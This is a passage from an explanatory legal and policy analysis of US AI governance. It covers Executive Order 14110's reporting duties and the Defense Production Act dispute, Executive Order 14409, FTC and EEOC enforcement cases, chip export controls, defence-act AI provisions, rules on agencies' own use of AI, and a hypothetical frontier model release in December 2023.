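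Commerce could have fixed this, since the order told it to update the technical conditions regularly. It could have lowered the threshold, which would have meant collecting reports on many harmless models, or added a test of dangerous abilities. It seems to have been considering a change in the other direction. In explaining a later proposal, the department said it expected updates to limit how many more companies would have to report as computing power grew (Federal Register, 2024). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the proposal on other grounds, criticising its use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024).

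### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

A foreign developer can rent a cluster from an American cloud company instead of owning one. Section 4.2 therefore told Commerce to propose rules requiring these companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. The companies would also have to bar foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers supplied the same information and verified their customers' identities.

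These rules had a different legal basis from the reports by developers. The White House cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in a letter to the Speaker of the House on the day Biden signed the order. The act lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The order relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. A wilful violation of the act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

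Here too the order set interim conditions, but a training run had to meet both: it had to use more than 10^26 operations and run on a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A foreign customer using 60,000 H100s at full speed could pass 10^26 operations in about 19 days, but the cloud company would not have had to report it because the cluster's capacity was too low. The order also did not require cloud companies to report on American customers, who would have had to report for themselves as developers, if at all.

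In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would require reports from cloud companies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) notes that the rule would apply only "if finalized as proposed". Commerce appears never to have finalised it, so cloud companies never owed these reports.

### Whether anyone owed a report in 2023

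No company owed a report under the order by the end of 2023. Commerce had 90 days from 30 October, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting duty. It issued its first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, according to the Federal Register.

The interim thresholds, which were in the order from the first day, did not themselves require companies to report, though a company that read the order in November could have concluded that it had to report any model above 10^26 operations at once. The text tells the Secretary to require compliance for those models, and she had not yet done so. If a company had finished a model of that size in December, it could have chosen not to report it without breaking any law.

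Shortly after the signing, the law firm Covington told clients in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that Commerce and other agencies might consult companies or take public comments before issuing final regulations.

Companies probably had little to report. In September 2024 Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that all or virtually all models in use had taken less computation than the model threshold. By outside estimates, the first released model to pass that threshold of 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. A company with definite plans for such a model may still have had to report those plans in 2024.

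### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards military needs. It also lets the president demand reports and records from "any person" when he considers them necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, which the act defines to include military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but an executive would take the risk of prison seriously.

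Commerce argued in the Federal Register that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore needed to know who was building these models and whether further development needed its support. Commerce also wanted the government to know whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It said the government needed the results of developers' own tests to prepare for hostile states or terrorists who might use the models to make weapons.

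The Commerce Department has long surveyed industries that matter to defence about their employment, suppliers, finances and research. Asking who could build these models, and with what equipment, was similar to that work. Asking whether a commercial chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen departed further from it, although the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security.

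Mehra (2025) makes the fullest objection in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. She argues that the power to collect information exists to support the rest of the act, which is meant to secure the supply of critical goods. Past presidents used the act for minerals, an oil pipeline in Alaska, and vaccines and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. In her view, even some recent uses went too far, including Biden's effort to speed up baby formula production. AI was not in short supply, and she thinks Biden was collecting information to prepare for future regulation of civilian technology.

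Mehra's historical examples are weaker evidence against the reporting duty than they look, because they mostly concern the president's powers to direct or pay for production. A study of an industry's capacity is meant to find weaknesses early, so it would make little sense to wait for a shortage before doing one. Mehra also describes the duty as resting on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias, but she quotes the order's opening sections. Section 4.2, which contains the duty, refers to national defence and critical infrastructure.

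She also concedes that the provision's broad wording makes Biden's reliance on it plausible, and she expects courts to accept a future order requiring AI companies to disclose security weaknesses in order to guard against foreign adversaries. Section 4.2 already required companies to report how they protected their training and their weights. Both sides agree that a president can demand some reports from AI developers, but they disagree about which ones.

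Mehra raises another problem under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under this doctrine, judges look for clear permission from Congress when an agency claims an extraordinary power of great economic or political significance. But the reporting burden was small. Commerce estimated it at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies, which is roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The department's own estimate left out any cost from delayed products, but a court would have had trouble finding great economic significance in a burden of that size.

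Her argument is most persuasive about the limits of the president's power. The armed forces buy phones, trucks and office software, so if the president may demand safety reports on anything the military might one day use, the power covers most of the economy. The act easily covers a single survey of who is building what, but demanding safety test results on a commercial product every three months, with no end date, begins to look like a regulatory scheme that Congress never voted for. No court appears to have ruled on the question before the order's revocation made it moot.

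### The survey and the rule Commerce proposed

Commerce sent its January 2024 survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. Three days later the White House announced that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" safety results and other vital information. Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) described the early work under the order as drawing the private sector into regulatory efforts "absent binding law". That description fits most of the order, but the survey rested on a statute with criminal penalties. By September the department had collected information from companies it surveyed.

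On 11 September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation to turn the single survey into regular reports. A company would notify the department each quarter if it planned, within six months, to conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a reportable cluster. Commerce would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last such activity, the company would have to confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

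The proposal clarified some of the counting rules by excluding sparsity from a cluster's capacity and counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It also dropped the condition that all of a cluster's machines be in one data centre and raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings would have had no reportable cluster under the original wording, but would have had to report them under the new wording if a fast enough network linked the buildings.

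Commerce's proposal had other gaps. It left biological models for a separate survey, and it applied the reporting duty to a "training run" above 10^26 operations, whereas the order had counted all the computation used to train a model. A developer that trained one model in two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations might have argued that neither run had to be reported, although Commerce could have answered that they were really a single run.

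The schedule did not guarantee that Commerce would receive test results before a model's release. Suppose a company notified Commerce in January of a planned training run, finished training at the end of April, tested the model in May and released it on 1 June. The answers it gave Commerce in April could not have covered the May tests. Its next notice was due on 15 July, and it would then have had 30 days to answer any questions. The test results might not have reached Commerce until mid-August, ten weeks after the release, unless Commerce had asked for them earlier.

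Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024. Commerce had not finalized it when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and appears never to have done so. The reporting duty had by then lasted 360 days since the survey. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could have issued a similar demand without going to Congress.

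### Executive Order 14409

For the next 16 months, Trump's policy was to remove rules on AI. He then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find many serious software flaws. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified way to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

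Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, which include companies that run critical infrastructure. The text sets no minimum period, so a single day of access would fit its terms.

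Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft of Trump's order would have made the review mandatory. A later draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House withdrew that version on 21 May, after Trump reportedly worried that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models.

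| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How a model qualifies | Training compute, under the interim thresholds | A classified measure of cyber ability |
| Who decides | The developer can calculate it | The director of the National Security Agency |
| What the government receives | Written reports, including test results | Access to the model |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Mainly cyberattacks |
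| Must developers take part? | Yes, once Commerce demanded reports | No |
| Can the government stop a release under the order? | No | No |

Access gives the government better evidence than a report, because it can run tests that the developer never thought of or preferred to avoid. Measuring ability also avoids the main fault of the compute threshold. If the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example were highly skilled at hacking, the 2026 order could cover it, whereas the old order would have missed it. But that model's danger is biological, so the 2026 order would miss it too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the change as an apparent shift of focus from AI safety to AI security. It also warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

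It is unclear how voluntary the framework is in practice. The order's section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or permits, but the order does not limit the government's powers under other laws, such as the power it used that summer to place export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Arnold & Porter notes that the order does not specify what might happen to a company that declines to take part. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing over a Defense Department label that barred defence contractors from using its technology.

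Some companies wanted a firmer rule. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI called for independent audits and for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by NIST's AI centre before release. The Decoder points out that this would also favour large, well-funded companies like OpenAI. Several leading developers had already agreed to let the centre test their models, so the framework changed less for them than one might expect from a new order.

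The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this but gave no details of the contents. The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It had still not published the text on 10 September, CBS News reported. Biden's thresholds were crude, but they were public, so anyone could work out which models they would miss, as above. Outsiders cannot do this for the new framework because its text is secret and its threshold is classified.

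## The binding law that applied to AI in 2023

Companies that built or used AI in 2023 had to obey the same laws as everyone else, but none owed a report under President Biden's order by the end of the year. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said in an agency press release in April, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Congress had written most of those laws long before ChatGPT, to deal with fraud, discrimination and the spread of military technology. They covered some of the harms from AI well and others hardly at all.

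### Old laws and new software

On 25 April 2023 Khan and three other officials, including Chopra and Clarke, explained which laws they had in mind. Their *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* gave examples of what each agency had already done.

| Agency | What it enforces | What it had done about software |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Consumer finance law | Told lenders that a complex or opaque model does not excuse breaking the law |
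| Justice Department, Civil Rights Division | Laws against discrimination, including in housing | Told a court that fair-housing law covers tenant-screening algorithms |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Laws against discrimination at work | Explained how disability law applies to hiring software |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Laws against unfair and deceptive business practices | Made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected |

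The joint statement was not binding. Its closing note disclaims any new rights or obligations and states that it is not enforceable. The duties came from the underlying statutes, which were already in force and which only Congress could repeal.

Some of these duties were stricter than anything in NIST's framework. The framework let lenders balance a model's accuracy against how well they could explain its decisions. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 already required them to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A bank could not lawfully reject people based solely on a model that gave no usable reasons, however accurately it predicted defaults.

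### A filter for birth dates

The EEOC settled its best-known case of the year in August. The defendants were three connected companies, together called iTutorGroup, that hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the case began when a woman over 55 applied with her real date of birth and the software automatically rejected her. She applied again with a more recent date of birth and got an interview.

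The EEOC sued in May 2022 under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967. It alleged that the companies had programmed their software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that this had excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. The parties filed their settlement on 9 August 2023, and a judge approved it on 8 September. The companies agreed to pay $365,000, or at most about $1,800 per applicant. They had stopped hiring in the United States by then, but if they started again, they would have to train their recruiters, stop asking for birth dates and offer interviews to the people they had allegedly turned away (EEOC, 2023). The EEOC would monitor them for at least five years. Because a judge had approved these terms, a court could punish a company for contempt if it broke them.

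Seyfarth's *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that neither the complaint nor the proposed settlement mentioned AI, although newspapers called this the EEOC's first lawsuit over AI in hiring. A spreadsheet could have applied the software's rule for rejecting applicants. The case is good evidence that an employer can't blame its software for unlawful discrimination, but weaker evidence of how the law applies to machine learning, because nobody had to work out why the system rejected anyone.

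If a model had instead learned from past hiring decisions to prefer recent graduates, it might reject most older applicants without ever seeing a birth date. The EEOC would probably have to argue "disparate impact", meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Two federal appeals courts had already held that outside job applicants cannot bring such claims under the age discrimination law. In April 2025, President Trump also issued an executive order directing agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The statute has not changed, but employers now have less reason to expect the EEOC to pursue these harder cases.

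Even in the easy case, it was unclear whether the law applied. The age discrimination law protects employees and job applicants, so the court first had to decide whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors. The parties settled before a judge could rule on that question.

### Facial recognition at Rite Aid

The FTC's main AI case of 2023 was against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the complaint, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The software compared shoppers' faces with a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them blurry stills from security cameras or pictures taken on employees' phones. When it reported a match, staff might follow the person, search them or call the police.

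The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches. It matched some shoppers to people suspected of offences thousands of miles away, and flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. False matches were more likely at stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones. Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about the system and discouraged employees from doing so.

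The FTC filed its complaint against Rite Aid and a proposed settlement on 19 December. The proposed order (FTC, 2023) rested on the agency's power over unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Shoppers who didn't know about the cameras could hardly avoid them. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had broken a 2010 order on data security.

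The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that held them to do the same. If it later used a similar system, it would have to warn people, investigate complaints and stop if it could not control the risks. The terms described by the FTC include no fine. Rite Aid, which was bankrupt, said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial-recognition allegations, and no court tested them.

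The order was also still a proposal at the end of 2023, so its specific ban was not yet in force. A federal judge entered the order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC. The legal duty not to treat customers unfairly, however, had applied all along.

Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* identifies the Rite Aid case as the first FTC case based on algorithmic bias. The FTC (2023) accused Rite Aid of failing to test the system or train its operators. These charges closely match NIST's voluntary subcategories on realistic testing and operator competence. After the case, a company that used an untested system on customers could expect the FTC to call the lack of testing unfair.

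Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wanted other companies to draw that lesson and, according to The Record, called the order "a baseline" for a programme of algorithmic fairness. Legally, though, a settlement binds only the company that signs it. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, was more realistic in EPIC's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023). He thought the FTC was outpacing Congress on AI but could only proceed case by case, and he wanted legislation. Enforcement was also slow, as Rite Aid had used the system for eight years and the FTC acted three years after it stopped.

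### The FTC's questions for OpenAI

Only one of the year's well-known enforcement actions targeted a frontier developer. On 13 July 2023 the Washington Post published a civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The 20-page document contained 49 multipart requests for information, by CIO Dive's count. A civil investigative demand works like a subpoena, but the FTC can issue it before any lawsuit exists. The recipient can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel it. If the recipient ignores it, the FTC can ask a federal court to order compliance.

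The FTC investigated whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy or data security, or to risks of harm to consumers, including damage to their reputations (Mintz, 2023). The second subject was unusual for the FTC. The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023) links it to chatbots' tendency to invent facts, and cites a Georgia radio host who sued OpenAI in June, alleging that ChatGPT had accused him of embezzlement.

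ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* reports that, besides asking about invented facts, the FTC asked where OpenAI got its training data, how it advertised the accuracy of its models, and what it had done about a bug that showed users the titles of other people's chats. The FTC also asked for complaints about "safety challenges" taken from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, including the spread of weapons and the discovery of software flaws. So a federal agency was using its legal powers to question a frontier developer about some of the dangers in Biden's order more than three months before he signed it.

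The FTC was asking only OpenAI, though, and only for information. Sam Altman said the company would work with the FTC and was confident that it followed the law (Hamilton, 2023, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC*). ArentFox Schiff notes that many such investigations end without action. The FTC had announced no result by the end of 2023 and appears to have brought no case from this inquiry since.

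The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It can get an order that controls the company's conduct, and fine the company if it disobeys. Several commentators therefore overstated what OpenAI stood to lose. Mintz mentions possible fines, and The Regulatory Review points to the $5 billion that Facebook paid in 2019, but Facebook paid for breaking an earlier FTC order. Even without a fine, an order might hurt a developer badly if it required the company to delete its models, as the Rite Aid settlement did.

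Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the committee that oversees the FTC, thought the agency had no right to ask. In a letter of 11 September posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), he argued that AI code can break the law only through its use. He said the FTC had traditionally dealt with harm caused by a product's use, and he compared policing a model's training data for bias to regulating the design of mobile phones to stop nuisance calls. He also feared that the FTC would end up judging lawful speech.

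His objection about speech is serious, since false statements aren't automatically illegal and the FTC's powers are limited to commerce. His objection to the demand itself is weaker. He asked whether the FTC, before sending the demand, had evidence that OpenAI had broken the law. The statute only requires reason to believe that a company has information relevant to unfair or deceptive practices, and an agency that needed proof before asking questions would seldom find it. But the distinction between use and design fairly describes the FTC's record. The case it filed three months later was against a shop for how it had used a tool.

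### Export controls on chips

Advanced AI faced one strict licensing rule in 2023, which applied to hardware exports. On 17 October the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chips that China could use to train large models. Exporters needed a licence to send covered chips to certain countries, and officials would normally refuse licences for exports to China or to companies headquartered there.

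The rule measures chips by "total processing performance". To calculate it, multiply the chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip at 4,800 or above is covered. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip before the H100, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, so its score is 624 × 8, which is also 4,992. Multiplying by the number of bits stops an exporter from changing the score by choosing a different precision. Biden's order, issued 13 days later, set a threshold for computing clusters without specifying the precision.

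The October 2022 version of the rule had set the same limit of 4,800, but it covered a chip only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it to China legally. The 2023 rule dropped the condition on data exchange.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
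|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |

Commerce also anticipated that a designer might split a powerful chip into smaller ones, so it added a test of "performance density", which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. Half an A100 would have a performance of only 2,496, well under the 4,800 threshold, but the same density. The rule covers any chip with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so the half-sized chip would need a licence too. A lower band covers some less dense chips.

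Nvidia could still sell its H20 chip in China under the new limits, and did so from 2024. The H20 scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one part of the lower band begins. The 2023 formula did not count memory, although the H20's fast memory matters a great deal when a trained model answers questions.

The controls rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which a company that broke them in 2023 could be fined about $350,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. Deliberate violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The changes took effect on 17 November, but Nvidia told investors that the government had applied the licensing requirement to its main data-centre chips from 23 October. Commerce could move this fast because the 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual requirement that an agency take public comments before issuing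 a rule. Commerce can also loosen the controls as quickly. The Trump administration required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, agreed that July to grant them, and in January 2026 began considering sales to China of some chips far above the 2023 limit.

None of this governed the models themselves. A developer in California could buy 50,000 H100s, train any model on them and release it without testing, and the chip rule would not have applied. A Chinese developer that could not buy A100s could generally still rent them from a cloud company, and Commerce asked for comments on this gap. In January 2025, the department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of some unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It dropped the rule that May, two days before companies had to start complying.

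### The defence act for 2024

Congress passed some provisions on AI in 2023 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, the annual law on military policy. The Senate approved the act by 87 votes to 13 and the House by 310 to 118, wider margins than any of the bills on private AI could have won, and Biden signed it on 22 December.

At least one law firm has credited the following year's defence act with the first AI provisions passed by that Congress. The statute book disproves this. The 2024 act is Public Law 118-31, and the first number means that the 118th Congress passed it, a year before the act for 2025. Four consecutive sections, 1542 to 1545, deal with AI:

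- The Pentagon's AI office had 180 days to set up a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws in foundation models that the military was building into its work.
- The Defense Department had 270 days to start a prize competition for technology that detects or watermarks AI-generated content.
- The Secretary of Defense had to produce plans and guidance on the department's use of AI, including generative AI.
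- The AI office had to study the weaknesses of military systems that use AI.

These duties were binding on the Defense Department, and only another statute could remove them. Like NIST's deadline for the AI RMF, they carried no penalty for lateness, so enforcement depended mainly on Congress questioning the department and controlling its money.

The act affected a frontier developer only if it chose to deal with the military. Outsiders might look for flaws in a model it had supplied, or it might enter the competition and win a prize. Its contract could require it to cooperate, but the act did not require any testing before a public release. The armed services committees write the defence act, and they have clear authority over what the Pentagon buys and uses. Imposing duties on private developers would have brought in the commerce and judiciary committees, along with the disagreements that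 had stalled the other bills.

### Agencies' own use of AI

Civilian agencies also had to list the ways they used AI. The Advancing American AI Act, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2022 as part of that year's defence act, required the Office of Management and Budget to make agencies prepare these lists and keep them up to date for five years. President Trump had ordered similar lists in 2020, but because the requirement was now in statute, a later president could not revoke it by order. The intelligence agencies were exempt.

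Agencies complied only partly. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had declared about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but that 15 of the 20 had submitted incomplete or inaccurate details. No official was fined. Still, an auditor could check agencies' actions against the law and publish the result, which nobody in government was doing for the companies' voluntary commitments.

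On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order, the budget office published draft rules for agencies' use of AI. The draft concentrated on systems that could affect people's safety or rights. Software that helped decide who received a government benefit, for example, would normally count as affecting rights. Before relying on it, the agency would have to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review it. The agency would also have to look for discrimination, tell people when the system contributed to a decision against them, and give them a way to reach a human being.

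Several of these steps came from the non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the budget office's draft would have made them binding on federal agencies. An agency that fell short would have to stop using the system, whereas NIST had not specified a consequence. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a step in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work.

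| | Draft | Final version | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 November 2023 | 28 March 2024 | 3 April 2025 |
| Uses that need extra safeguards | Those affecting safety or rights | Those affecting safety or rights | "High-impact" uses |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 August 2024 | 1 December 2024 | April 2026 |
| Was it binding on agencies? | No | Yes, until replaced | Yes |

Comments on the draft closed on 5 December, so at the end of 2023 agencies did not yet have to follow any of it. The Trump administration's replacement put more emphasis on adopting AI quickly but kept the basic scheme, including testing before use, human oversight and a requirement to stop using systems that don't comply. The scheme is one of the few safety policies from Biden's order to have survived in substance, perhaps because presidents of both parties need to manage their own agencies.

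Rules like these can influence companies through purchasing, since a supplier that wants government business may have to provide test results. But an agency that bought a frontier model to summarise letters would mostly have needed evidence of how well the model summarised them. The rules gave the agency no control over the version the developer sold to everyone else.

### A frontier release in December 2023

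A hypothetical American company plans to release a new chatbot on 15 December 2023. It trained the model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, more than any known model at the time and above the threshold in Biden's order. Two employees spent a weekend asking the model about biology and now worry that it could help a student make a dangerous pathogen. The company has not signed the White House commitments. Its lawyers review the release one decision at a time.

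| Decision | What federal law required |
|---|---|
| How to advertise the model | Claims had to be truthful and have evidence behind them |
| How to handle users' data | The company had to keep its privacy promises, take reasonable care over security and follow the law on children's data |
| Whom to serve abroad | It could not serve people or countries barred by US sanctions |
| Where to send its chips | It needed a licence to ship the most powerful ones to China |
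| Whether to hire experts to investigate the biological risk | No specific rule |
| Whether to tell the government about it | No duty, unless an agency demanded the information |
| How to protect the weights from theft | No rule for frontier models in general |
| Whether to publish the weights | No rule for frontier models in general |
| What test result should stop the release | No specific rule |

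Size did not matter, because Commerce had not yet imposed the order's reporting duty. The company also faced ordinary legal risks that had little to do with catastrophe. Authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman were suing OpenAI and Meta over the use of their books in training, as Hamilton reports, and the courts had not decided whether such training was lawful. If the company used its own model to screen job applicants, the EEOC could treat it like any other employer.

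The criminal law on weapons would probably not have stopped the release either. A federal statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the learner plans one. A company that offers a chatbot to the public and hopes nobody misuses it does not intend a violent crime or know of a particular user's plan to commit one.

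The government's best chance of stopping the release was the FTC. The commission can ask a federal court to block a practice that is about to violate the rules against unfairness, before anyone is hurt. It could also argue that a product can be unfair to people who never bought it. In 2021 it banned SpyFone, which sold software for secretly tracking other people's phones, from the surveillance business, and the ban mostly protected people who were not SpyFone's customers. ArentFox Schiff thought a similar theory might apply to a tool that made data breaches easy for anyone. A lawyer could extend the argument to a tool that made pathogens easier to produce.

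The FTC would have been unlikely to win. It would have had to persuade a judge that the injury was likely, with no agreed method for measuring the danger and only a weekend's testing as evidence. The company would have cited the benefits of a general-purpose assistant for millions of people, which the law requires the court to weigh. Cruz and others would have argued that Congress never gave the FTC that power. Above all, the FTC would have needed to know about the two employees' concerns before 15 December, and nothing required the company to tell it.

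The Commerce Department could have tried to restrict exports of the model, as the administration did with two of Anthropic's models in 2026, but that would not have prevented a release inside the United States.

After a disaster, victims could have sued for negligence under state law, and the two employees' notes would have become important evidence. The risk of a lawsuit gave the company a reason to investigate further before the release, although a badly advised company could also have seen it as a reason not to write anything down.
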